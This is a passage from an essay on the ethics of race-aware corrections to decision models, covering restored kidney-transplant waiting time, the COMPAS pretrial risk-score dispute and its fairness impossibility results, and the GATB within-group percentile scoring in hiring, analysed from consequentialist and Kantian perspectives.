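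Other candidates have a stronger objection than that they moved down the list: restored waiting time can start before a hospital registers the patient, while waiting time that depends on an eGFR normally can't. For example, a white candidate and a Black candidate might have had the same blood result two years before registration, with eGFRs estimated at 19 and 22 respectively. Only the Black candidate now gets credit for those two years.

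The reason for the difference is that a hospital could have registered the white patient and started the clock at once, whereas the race term would have kept the Black patient's clock stopped. But the credit assumes that doctors would have sent the Black patient for registration as soon as the estimate reached 20, which they often don't do for patients of any race. According to Poff, some members of the network's committees made a version of this argument for excluding candidates who had qualified through dialysis, because late referral rather than the equation may have delayed some of them. The majority kept these candidates in, reasoning that an inflated estimate can itself cause a late referral.

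Both sides are right about some patients, but no one can tell from the records which ones. The policy probably gives some people more time than they lost because of the equation, and gives others, such as those without records, much less. Dealing with late referral directly, whatever the patient's race, would be fairer to everyone, but it would be a different and much larger reform.

### Lawsuits, and what waiting time cannot repair

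The restoration is a group-aware correction because only Black candidates can receive it, so it can be challenged as disparate treatment. Its defenders can reply that race alone doesn't qualify anyone, since a candidate also needs a test result showing that the old equation kept them above the threshold. The network could have covered nearly the same people without mentioning race, by offering time to anyone whose estimate a laboratory had multiplied.

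Opponents of racial criteria in transplant policy have mostly targeted measures other than restored waiting time. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued that a Medicare payment scheme for transplant hospitals violated civil rights law and the Constitution's equal protection clause. According to The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, the agency responsible then stated in a rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 that allocation decisions "should not be made on the basis of race". The rule concerns the payment scheme and does not change restored waiting time, but a future challenge to the restoration could use the same principle.

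Black patients brought the lawsuits over the race term itself. UNOS faced at least 10 of them by October 2024 (Robinson, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, 2024). One plaintiff, Anthony Randall, received a kidney after he sued, but believes he would have had it by 2022 without the race term (Offner, 2025). In February 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles was considering whether to let a case against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital proceed as a class action (Daily Journal, *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit*, 2026). That same month, a court ruled that a Black veteran could proceed with a discrimination claim against UNOS.

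UNOS has argued in one proposed class action that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*. Whether or not this argument succeeds in court, it is a weak moral defence, because the network set the threshold of 20 and ordered its list by whatever estimates the hospitals sent. Anyone who uses a model's output to make decisions has some responsibility to find out how the model produces it. The hospitals that chose the equation share that responsibility, so a patient may have a fair claim against several organizations.

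The lawsuits also show where the duty of repair and utilitarian reasoning reach different conclusions. Earlier priority doesn't help someone who already has a transplant or who died waiting, so a utilitarian who looks only at the list has nothing left to fix. Someone who believes in a duty of repair will think the patient or the family is still owed an apology, and perhaps money.

More cases of this kind are likely. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) finds that a growing number of specialties and hospitals are abandoning race-based tools, but The Markup counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025. Khazanchi has called for remedies for patients harmed by race-based lung tests. Those tests affect injured workers' compensation, where repair should be easier to justify because an insurer can pay a worker what it owes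 without taking anything from another patient.

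## Pretrial risk scores: weighing harms across groups

Changing the target largely fixed the care-management model, and adding a second blood marker makes the kidney equation more accurate, but courts that use risk scores have no remedy as good. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and a judge may use it to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Overestimating the risk can put a harmless person in jail, and underestimating it can free someone who then commits a crime. A correction that shifts errors from one group to another therefore also shifts these serious harms.

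### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which runs from 1 to 10 and is made by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS does not use race as an input, but in May 2016 the news organization ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's reporters compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years, treating scores of 5 and above as higher risk (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). The table combines their error rates with counts from *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). The last row follows from the others.

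| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the data | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Lower-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the figures in the third and fourth rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, which means that people flagged as high risk are equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. The last row roughly supports this. The score is also close to calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) found in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*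 that 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended. ProPublica answered Northpointe that predictive parity reflects the view of the customers, mainly judges, and that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

Both sides counted the same false alarms, but Northpointe divided them by the number of people flagged and ProPublica by the number of people with no new arrest.

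Critics also found faults in the analysis, but none of them removes the gap. Some thought the cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova shows that the error rates still differ substantially at a cut-off of 7. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high, but the mistake had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

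### Why the two measures conflict

Chouldechova proves that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides. Take a group of N people, and let p be its base rate, the share who will reoffend. The score misses some of these people, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, so it correctly flags Np(1 − FNR). Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who will reoffend. For every correct flag there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the N(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

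FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Predictive parity means that PPV is the same in both groups. If the score also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, the only term on the right side of the equation that can differ is p/(1 − p), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 40%. In both groups, the score flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags are reoffenders. In the first group it flags 300 reoffenders and 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second it flags 240 reoffenders and 160 of the 600 who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is about 27%.

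Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a version that needs no cut-off. They consider a calibrated score whose average among future reoffenders is the same in each group, and whose average among everyone else is also the same in each group. A score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately still requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a court that replaced COMPAS with a panel of experienced officers would face the same conflict.

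The theorem treats people's behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows that the conflict can disappear if behaviour responds to the consequences of a classification. In its design, an institution first randomizes some decisions until the groups' error rates match. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards until both groups behave alike, which makes the base rates equal. However, the same classification may then have different consequences in different groups. A court using this design might have to hold Black and white defendants on different terms even when they have the same flag, which seems worse than the inequality it was trying to remove.

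### When detention does more good than harm

The court must decide whether to detain a particular person, so a consequentialist would begin by working out when detention does more good than harm, not by choosing between the two measures.

Let p now be the probability that this defendant would reoffend if released. Detaining someone who would reoffend averts harm worth B, and detaining someone who would not costs C. (B has to be a net figure, because a utilitarian also counts what jail does to the person who would have reoffended.) On average, detention gains pB and costs (1 − p)C, so the court should detain when

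pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C/(B + C)

With B = 3 and C = 2, the threshold is 2/5, or 0.4. If the court detains ten people at that risk, the four who would have reoffended account for a gain of 12, and the six who would not have account for a loss of 12. Detaining ten people at a risk of 0.5 gives a net gain of 5, and detaining ten at 0.3 gives a net loss of 5.

This is already enough to criticize some uses of COMPAS. Larson and colleagues found that its predictions of violent crime were right only 20% of the time. With these values, jailing five people it flags for violent crime prevents 3 units of harm and causes 8. A court could still defend detaining people with the highest scores, but not everyone it flags.

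The rule includes neither race nor base rates. If B and C are the same for everyone, one threshold applies to everyone, and a calibrated score will then produce unequal false positive rates. Long argues that this inequality is not unfair in itself. Suppose a teacher's B grades are right 80% of the time in each of two classes. In one class, 20 students deserve an A and 2 of them wrongly get a B. In the other, 10 deserve an A and 4 wrongly get a B. The false B rates are 10% and 40%. The teacher would have marked the same paper by the same standard in either class, so one of the 4 can complain about the mistake but not about being in the class with the much higher false B rate.

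Long also imagines a court that uses the score to give money to people at high risk. Equalizing false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, which would deny some of them the money.

This argument seems right about the arithmetic, but the classroom analogy is limited because a defendant's race may well affect his arrest record, whereas a student's class does not change what is in his paper. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same crime. A score that predicts arrests would then understate the danger from white defendants. This is less of a worry for violent crime, where the racial make-up of arrests matches what victims report, than for minor offences, where equal calibration to arrests may conceal unequal treatment.

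Long accepts different thresholds for different groups when the harms differ, and sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and their communities. If C is 3 for one group, its threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If jail is also harder on members of that group who would have reoffended, B falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 0.6. These thresholds don't depend on base rates, so they need not equalize any error rate.

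A miscalibrated score can have the opposite effect without anyone intending it. In another of Long's examples, a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, and judges who don't know this detain everyone with an 8. They in effect apply a lower risk threshold to Black defendants, as though detaining a harmless Black person mattered less.

Group averages are a crude guide to C. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that detaining the sole carer of young children does more damage than detaining someone without children. A court that asked about dependants, work and health would estimate the harm better than one that inferred it from race, and it would also protect a white single mother. But Long asks whether a court that estimates harm person by person might be readier to detain irritating people, since fewer people would miss them. A utilitarian who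 looks only at the individual case has trouble objecting. A rule utilitarian can reply that courts which ranked defendants by popularity would soon do great harm.

### What equal rates would have cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to estimate how much requiring equal rates across racial groups would reduce public safety. They trained a new model on 3,377 defendants, without using race, to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. For each of three fairness measures, they then looked for the safest rule that satisfied it. One measure, conditional parity, requires equal detention rates across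 racial groups among people with similar numbers of past convictions.

| Measure | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

A court with 1,000 defendants jails 300 under each rule. Equalizing false positive rates requires lowering the threshold for white defendants, so the court jails 42 white defendants it would have released under the single threshold and releases 42 riskier Black defendants in their place.

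The calculation behind these figures treats every violent crime as equally bad and every detention as equally harmful. If detention is worse for Black defendants, part of what the table shows as a harm is really a benefit. The calculation also uses arrests to measure crime and counts them over two years. Most people wait much less time than that for trial, so the estimates probably exaggerate the crime that pretrial detention could prevent. It also leaves out later effects, such as a lost job that makes another offence more likely. The table does show that equal rates can harm people, but it isn't enough for a utilitarian to judge whether the trade is worth making.

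Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the harm while keeping one threshold. A court can collect better data so that it makes fewer mistakes, raise the threshold for everyone so that fewer harmless people of any race go to jail, or replace jail with supervision in the community, which does much less harm to people wrongly rated high risk. For a consequentialist, these are serious alternatives to adjusting the score, much as the rent records were for the lender. A single threshold also has a legal advantage, since US courts would probably apply their strictest standard of review to thresholds that depend on race.

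### What the fairness measures leave out

*On Consequentialism and Fairness* makes three criticisms of fairness measures that are presented as being about outcomes, and all three apply to pretrial risk scores. First, the measures count only the people who receive a score. A false positive rate leaves out the defendant's children and the person a released defendant attacks. Second, they cover only the immediate decision and leave out its later effects. Third, they assign value only to one statistical pattern, so a night in jail and six months in jail both count as "detained".

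The paper acknowledges difficulties with its own approach, beginning with how to measure value. Nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's well-being with another's, and a simple sum ignores how unequally the benefits fall. The threshold for detention depends heavily on how harms are weighed. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is about 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. A court that used a ratio of 15 would detain sixteen people to stop one of them from reoffending. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* concludes that any choice of values is political and that decision-makers should seek out a wide range of views. This suggests that elected officials should set the ratio in public, rather than a software company building it into a cut-off.

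A common answer to the problem of uncertainty is that people should do whatever they have reason to believe will turn out best. The paper's objections are that this seems to excuse anyone who understands the world poorly, and that it ignores the effort of working out the consequences. Following a good general rule saves some of that effort, but finding the rule also takes effort.

The remaining difficulty is discounting, or giving effects less weight the further off they are. There is no obvious moral reason to do this, because a child whose life goes worse in 2040 matters as much as one today. But distant effects are hard to predict, so the paper sets a high standard for policies that impose a definite burden now for a possible gain later. An official who wants to jail more people this year in the hope of deterring the next generation would have trouble meeting that standard.

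These problems matter less for comparing options than for setting exact thresholds. For example, if supervision prevents about as much crime as jail, we can conclude that it is better without knowing the precise value of C.

### Levelling down and zero-sum corrections

A court could also close the gap in false positive rates by levelling down, jailing more harmless white defendants until their rate rose from 14% to 32%. This would not help any Black defendant. The philosopher Derek Parfit used such cases to argue against the view that equality is valuable in itself, since that view implies that the change is an improvement in at least one respect.

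The police could even close the gap by arresting about 1,600 more Black residents who posed no risk, if COMPAS gave them all low scores. The same 805 false alarms would then be divided by a much larger total, and the Black false positive rate would fall from 44.9% to about the white rate. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness measures are especially prone to this kind of failure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and they show that enforcing a fairness measure can harm the people it is meant to protect.

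Corrections seem to level down more often in some kinds of model than in others. Earlier studies found that levelling down was common in image and language models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked for the same effect in models that work from tables of records, as risk scores do. They tested eight correction methods on 44 tasks, which combined four types of model with five datasets, including COMPAS, and ran each method 20 times on each task.

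In tasks involving a single trait such as race or sex, Chen and colleagues compared a corrected model with an uncorrected one 256 times. The disadvantaged group's rate of favourable outcomes rose significantly in 64% of the comparisons and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. Reweighting, for example, raised the average rate for disadvantaged groups from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered it for advantaged groups from 48.9% to 44.6%. They call this pattern zero-sum. They suspect that it differs from the results for images because large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly and then fail on new cases, whereas corrections to simpler models carry over better to new cases.

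"Zero-sum" is a little misleading because the study counts favourable decisions, not how much good they do. As with places on the transplant list, one group can gain as many favourable decisions as another loses without the harms balancing out.

Chen and colleagues also applied the best of the eight methods, MirrorFair, to the disadvantaged group alone. That group did about as well as before, and the advantaged group did better than under the full correction in 19 of 32 tasks. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in 28 tasks. The gap between the groups' rates was significantly wider in 16, but Chen and colleagues describe the result as a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody is better off and nobody is worse off.

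This result is attractive for a scholarship with room for a few more students, but in the COMPAS tasks the favourable outcome is a prediction that someone won't reoffend. Giving it to more people means releasing some who are more dangerous, and their future victims do not appear in the data. The improvement is harmless only if we count just the people with scores, which is the first thing *On Consequentialism and Fairness* warned against.

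### One person's liberty and other people's safety

Kantians reject the assumption, made in the argument so far, that a court may add up harms to different people and act on the total. A person awaiting trial is legally innocent, and the threshold rule would jail them for what people with similar records tend to do. Their detention makes others safer, but if they would not have reoffended, they get nothing in return. This looks very much like using someone merely as a means. The objection does not depend on a large imbalance. The rule would permit detaining one person to give many others small gains, although none of them could claim a comparable loss.

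Long accepts that needless detention arguably violates a right, and finds it plausible that detaining people who would have reoffended does too. A consequentialist could make C larger to count these violations as serious harms. Robert Nozick called such a view a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it misunderstood what rights are. It would let a court violate one person's rights whenever this prevents enough violations elsewhere, which a right is supposed to rule out.

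A utilitarian can fairly reply that the people whom detention protects are also individuals. Someone attacked by a released defendant could ask why the court gave their safety so little weight. Kantians who allow any pretrial detention, say of a man who has threatened to kill a witness, must also say how sure the court has to be before detaining someone. Long quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks it urgent for deontologists to explain how to handle "duty under doubt". Until they do, they may be relying on an unstated threshold of their own.

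Utilitarians also say that the conflict shrinks once we count every consequence. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* argues this way about the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, since nobody would want to live under a policy that allowed it. A state that readily jailed people on statistical grounds would likewise spread fear and lose the cooperation of witnesses. This is probably true, but it makes the defendant's liberty depend on how other people react. If the public felt safer with a threshold of 6% and cared little about who was in jail, the calculation could favour detaining fifteen harmless people to stop one offender. Here the Kantian objection seems decisive. A sensible court would refuse to detain anyone below some substantial level of risk, even if detention would do more good than harm overall, and would weigh harms and benefits only above that level.

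Kantians can also comment on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Eidelson's view that a decision-maker may use statistics about groups but must also pay attention to how a person's own choices set them apart. It also reports Grant's concern that poor defendants who would not reoffend have trouble proving it, because they share an address and other warning signs with people who would. A hearing at which the defendant can respond to the score partly meets both concerns.

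Corrections must also be justifiable to each person they affect. A court would struggle to tell one of the 42 newly jailed white defendants that he was jailed to balance a percentage between groups. It could much more easily tell a riskier defendant that she was released because jail would have left her children alone, and that reason would apply to a defendant of any race.

### What a good court and vendor would attend to

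A judge with practical wisdom would first ask what the score predicts. In Broward County, defendants with a higher-risk COMPAS score had roughly a 60% chance of a new arrest, possibly for something minor, so "high risk" did not necessarily mean dangerous. The judge would also consider what the score omits, including whether the defendant could safely go home under supervision.

Justice as a virtue includes caring equally about the people one judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Babic and Johnson King to look for this equal care in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the ProPublica data, there were about 150 false alarms for every 100 missed reoffenders among Black defendants, and about 76 among white defendants. It looks as if the court is more afraid of releasing Black people than white people. But Hellman warns that the ratio also depends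 on base rates, so a difference only suggests unfairness. A conscientious judge would take it as a reason to investigate before changing any threshold.

Ignoring the score is not obviously more virtuous. The encyclopedia also cites Albright's finding that judges with discretion were more likely to override a lenient recommendation and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. A judge who trusts their own impressions over the software should be willing to let others check those impressions as they would check the software.

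The relevant virtues for the company that sells the score are honesty and diligence. COMPAS is proprietary, so defendants cannot fully inspect a score that may lead to their being jailed. It draws on 137 features, although the company says it uses only six for pretrial predictions. Long cites a finding that a model with just two features, age and the number of past arrests, does about as well as COMPAS. An honest vendor would tell its customers this, even if they might then stop paying for the score.

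Diligence also means checking more than whether a score is calibrated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a calibrated score that still discriminates. In their example, 20% of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The score sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the differences among white defendants and gives them all 20%. It is accurate on average for both races, yet the court detains only Black defendants. The researchers found no evidence that any organization had done this on purpose, but they warn that carelessness could have a similar effect. Northpointe's reply to ProPublica, that its score was calibrated, does not rule out this kind of discrimination.

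## Hiring: adjusting scores by race and hiding race from the model

When an employer has only one vacancy, a correction that helps one applicant usually denies the job to another. Courts have more room to compromise, because they can soften the effects of a bad risk score by supervising defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Americans have tried two opposite methods in hiring. An employment agency compared each applicant only with others of the same race, whereas developers try to stop a model from using race at all. Kantians are divided over both methods because they disagree about what it takes to respect an applicant as an individual.

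### One score, three percentiles

The US Employment Service, which supported a network of public job centres, gave many applicants the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), twelve timed tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic and finger dexterity. The GATB predates machine learning but was a statistical model of the same general kind, since researchers had checked its scores against supervisors' ratings of people already in work. From 1981 the service converted scores to percentiles within three groups: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and everyone else. Job centres then referred the applicants with the highest percentiles to employers.

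For professional jobs such as accounting and nursing, the conversion tables turned a raw score of 300 into the 87th percentile for a Black applicant, the 74th for a Hispanic applicant and the 47th for anyone else. Each figure is roughly the share of that group's test-takers who scored lower. On a list ranked by percentile, a Black applicant with a raw score of 300 came ahead of all but the top 13% of white applicants. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the 87th percentile is 1.13 standard deviations above the group's average and the 47th is 0.08 below it, so the conversion raised a Black applicant by about 1.2 standard deviations relative to a white applicant with the same raw score.

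In 1986 the Justice Department objected that this was illegal discrimination against white applicants. The Labor Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the test, and the academy's committee published *Fairness in Employment Testing*, edited by Hartigan and Wigdor, in 1989. The committee defended the adjustment, mainly because the test was not very good.

### Why a weak test turns away able workers

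The committee put the test's validity, the correlation between scores and job performance, at about 0.3, so scores accounted for about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in performance. Black applicants scored about one standard deviation lower than white applicants on average, but the gap in their rated job performance was only about a third as large. A cut-off on raw scores therefore excluded many more Black applicants than the gap in performance would have justified.

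A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose minority applicants average one standard deviation lower on the test and 0.3 standard deviations lower in job performance, and that the correlation between test scores and job performance is 0.3 in both groups. Call applicants "able" if they would perform at least as well as the average majority worker. Half of the majority applicants and 38% of the minority applicants are able. The table compares a single cut-off at the majority's average score with a rule that refers the top half of each group.

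| | Single cut-off | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Able majority applicants referred | 60% | 60% |
| Able minority applicants referred | 23% | 62% |
| Less able majority applicants referred | 40% | 40% |
| Able, among majority applicants referred | 60% | 60% |
| Able, among minority applicants referred | 56% | 47% |

Under the single cut-off, an able minority applicant is less likely to be referred than a majority applicant who is *not* able. This illustrates the committee's argument that a weak test's errors fall mostly on able people in the lower-scoring group. Scoring applicants by percentile within their own group gives these people about the same chance as able people in other groups. The argument applies only to imperfect tests, since a perfect test would pass every able applicant.

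The adjustment gives able applicants in the two groups nearly equal chances of referral (60% and 62%), but referred applicants in the two groups are no longer equally likely to be able (60% and 47%). The COMPAS dispute involved the same trade-off.

Critics had several good objections. In the example, two applicants with the same raw score are equally likely to be able, whatever their group. An able white applicant who tests badly suffers the same error as an able Black applicant who does, but the conversion helps only the Black applicant. The groups were also very coarse, so a Black surgeon's daughter got the full adjustment while a white miner's son or a recent refugee from Vietnam got none.

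Another complaint was about secrecy, since an employer who saw "87th percentile" would naturally take it to mean the 87th percentile of all applicants. The committee proposed giving employers and applicants both the percentile within the group, with the group named, and the estimated probability that the applicant would perform better than average.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Act makes it unlawful, in selecting or referring people for jobs, to "adjust the scores of" or "use different cutoff scores for" employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Kantians have arguments both for and against the ban.

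### The Kantian case against adjusting scores

Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, make the first objection to group-aware correction. For Kant, a person's worth does not depend on any particular characteristic. Mougan and Brand argue that viewing a person through a trait such as ethnicity, and altering a decision because of it, "erodes the intrinsic value of each individual". The white applicant who scores 300 has a complaint of this kind, because the job centre would have ranked the same answers far higher if the applicant had been Black.

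The second objection is that the correction uses some people for a social goal. Mougan and Brand draw on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who argues that all value is value *for* someone. If a job would give Adam more pleasure than it would give Eve, a utilitarian gives it to Adam. That is good for Adam and worse for Eve, and nobody enjoys the total. So telling an applicant displaced by the correction that society as a whole has gained does not answer their complaint.

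These objections are weaker than they first appear, because a person can lose a competition without being used. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the plan could work without the person it harms. When a lender levels down by refusing good borrowers in the better-off group, the plan cannot work without those borrowers, because refusing them is what makes the percentages equal. The Employment Service's plan was to find able Black workers whom the test had missed, and it would have worked just as well if the displaced white applicant had never applied. The burden on that applicant still has to be justified, but nobody used the applicant merely as a means.

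The Kantian objection to secrecy is harder to answer. The victim of a false promise cannot agree to the deception because they don't know about it. An employer who mistakes a percentile within a racial group for a percentile among everyone and an applicant who thinks the number describes how they did are in a similar position, however good the intentions behind the practice. The committee's proposal to name the group would have removed this objection, but it would probably have made the practice politically impossible.

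As with the lender's lottery, a company can also use the people a correction favours, if it hires Black applicants only to improve its figures and gives no thought to whether they will do well there.

### The duty not to be indifferent

Kant's ethics includes a duty to help others. In the *Groundwork*, a man who is doing well sees others struggling and decides that their troubles are not his concern. Kant thinks a world in which everyone followed this maxim could exist, but that the man could not will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. The formula of humanity leads to the same duty, since treating people as ends includes furthering their ends where we can. Mougan and Brand object to decisions based on group characteristics, but immediately afterwards accept that preference for underprivileged groups may be permissible because of this duty to help.

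Their two statements conflict unless something ranks them. Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties helps rank them. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to deceive, forbids particular acts. The duty to help is imperfect, so it requires people to take others' needs seriously but leaves them some choice about whom to help and how. On the usual reading, nobody may break a perfect duty to fulfil an imperfect one. The duty to help therefore cannot justify adjusting a score if doing so wrongs the applicant who moves down, but it is a good reason for the adjustment if that applicant is only disappointed.

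A defender can also argue that correcting for the test's errors looks less like charity than like something the state owes Black test-takers. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant remarks that the rich are mostly able to be generous because a government's injustice has favoured some people over others, and he doubts whether their help deserves to be called beneficence. Many of the Black adults who took the GATB in 1981 had attended legally segregated schools, and a government agency then ranked them by a test of what people learn in school.

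Whether the displaced applicant has a valid complaint depends largely on what they were entitled to. Doing better on a test that accounts for 9% of the variation in performance doesn't give anyone a right to a job, but applicants do have a right to honest consideration on grounds that bear on the work. I think the Kantian should therefore say that adjusting for a known defect in the test can be justified only if it is done openly. But the duty of aid leaves room to choose how to help, and this also counts against adjusting scores by race. If a job centre could find able applicants with a work sample or a trial period, it would help the same people without assigning anybody to a race.

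### What treating someone as an individual means

Both sides say they want to treat applicants as individuals. This can't mean avoiding generalizations, because using a test score to predict performance is a generalization. An employer who rejects someone for scoring 280 relies on how other people who scored 280 have performed.

In *We Are All Different*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) argues that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information we can reasonably get, including statistics. On this view, race is not ruled out in principle, but it matters only if it adds information. In the worked example, it adds none once the employer knows the score, because applicants with equal scores have equal prospects. Converting scores to within-group percentiles even removes information, since nobody can recover the raw score from the percentile without knowing the group.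 Lippert-Rasmussen's test therefore favours collecting more information over converting the scores.

In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), discussed earlier in connection with pretrial detention, Benjamin Eidelson argues that decision-makers should take reasonable account of evidence about how people have shaped their lives through their own choices, and should not treat those choices as if group membership determined them. A score of 300 from someone who left a poor school at sixteen and studied at night may reflect more effort than the same score from a graduate. But race is a bad guide to which applicants have that history, and an interviewer can ask them about it directly.

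Mougan and Brand describe a case that fails both tests. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams, England's exam regulator Ofqual calculated grades partly from the past results of each student's school. An outstanding student at a school with poor results could lose a grade because of how earlier students had done, even though the student's own work was there to be assessed. The GATB conversion also judged people partly by comparison with a group they hadn't chosen, but it did so to offset a disadvantage, whereas Ofqual's method passed one on. A Kantian can care about that difference and still want both institutions to assess each person more closely.

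### Can a fairness measure be Kantian?

Mougan and Brand sort the statistical measures of fairness by moral theory. They class measures that use only a model's predictions as deontological, because these concern the model's conduct. The main ones are demographic parity, counterfactual fairness (a person's prediction would be the same if that person had belonged to another group) and individual fairness (similar people get similar predictions). Mougan and Brand class measures that compare predictions with actual outcomes, such as equal opportunity, as utilitarian, because these concern consequences. Twelve of the fourteen group measures in one survey compare predictions with outcomes, and they conclude that the field leans heavily towards utilitarianism.

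Kant would be unlikely to approve of demographic parity, because an employer can meet it carelessly or for the wrong reasons. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price. The shopkeeper may do so because it is honest or because it is good for business, and only the first reason gives the act moral worth. Selection rates likewise don't show an employer's reasons. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* classes demographic parity as a narrow outcome measure because it assigns value to one pattern of results. Mougan and Brand warn against merely "meeting some decision quota", and give demographic parity as the example.

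Their comparison with the law has a similar problem. They link demographic parity to disparate treatment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the measure resembles disparate impact. An employer who enforces it by setting a different cut-off for each race engages in disparate treatment. They also claim that a model which approves people at random treats everyone equally but can produce unequal errors. Under their own definitions, random approval doesn't produce unequal errors, because a lottery that approves 30% of applicants approves 30% of the qualified in every group, which satisfies equal opportunity.

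They add that measures based on predictions are easier to compute, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is a real practical advantage, but it would be odd if a duty to people depended on which records were easiest to get.

Individual fairness has a better claim to be Kantian, because it says something about each person rather than about averages. It requires that

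d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′)

so the difference between two people's predictions can be no more than a constant L times the difference between the people. All the moral difficulty is in the second distance. Someone has to decide whether 300 from a bad school is "similar" to 300 from a good one, which is the question the GATB dispute was about.

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, matches principles to measures differently. He treats correct and mistaken predictions as goods and burdens to distribute, and asks which measure each principle of distribution supports. His principles give the following results in the worked example.

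| Principle | What it examines | Single cut-off | Top half of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: designers answer for the classifications they aim at | Referral rates | 50% and 16% | 50% and 50% |
| Intent, second measure | Able, among those referred | 60% and 56% | 60% and 47% |
| Compensation: nobody should wrongly miss a benefit because of their group | Able people turned away | 40% and 77% | 40% and 38% |
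| Libertarian: do not enlarge existing gaps | Gap in that error, against a 12-point gap in ability | Over 35 points | About 2 points |

A fourth principle, desert, requires equal treatment of people who are alike in what they have earned through effort. Its verdict depends on which traits count as earned. In its broadest form, where being qualified is enough, it becomes equal opportunity. (On this principle an employer might consider past work and ignore the applicant's parents' education, however well that predicted performance.)

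In this example, the raw score triples an existing gap. This makes the libertarian row surprising, because people who oppose government efforts to equalize outcomes might be expected to prefer the raw score. But Leben's idea that a group "contributes" its base rate to the classification is strained, because no applicant agreed to pool their abilities with others of the same race.

Leben classes desert as a deontological principle, so he counts equal opportunity as deontological, while Mougan and Brand count it as utilitarian. Both classifications are defensible, because people can want the same statistic for different reasons. Their reason determines which theory they are applying, so a Kantian auditor has to ask for it.

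### Removing race from a model's activations

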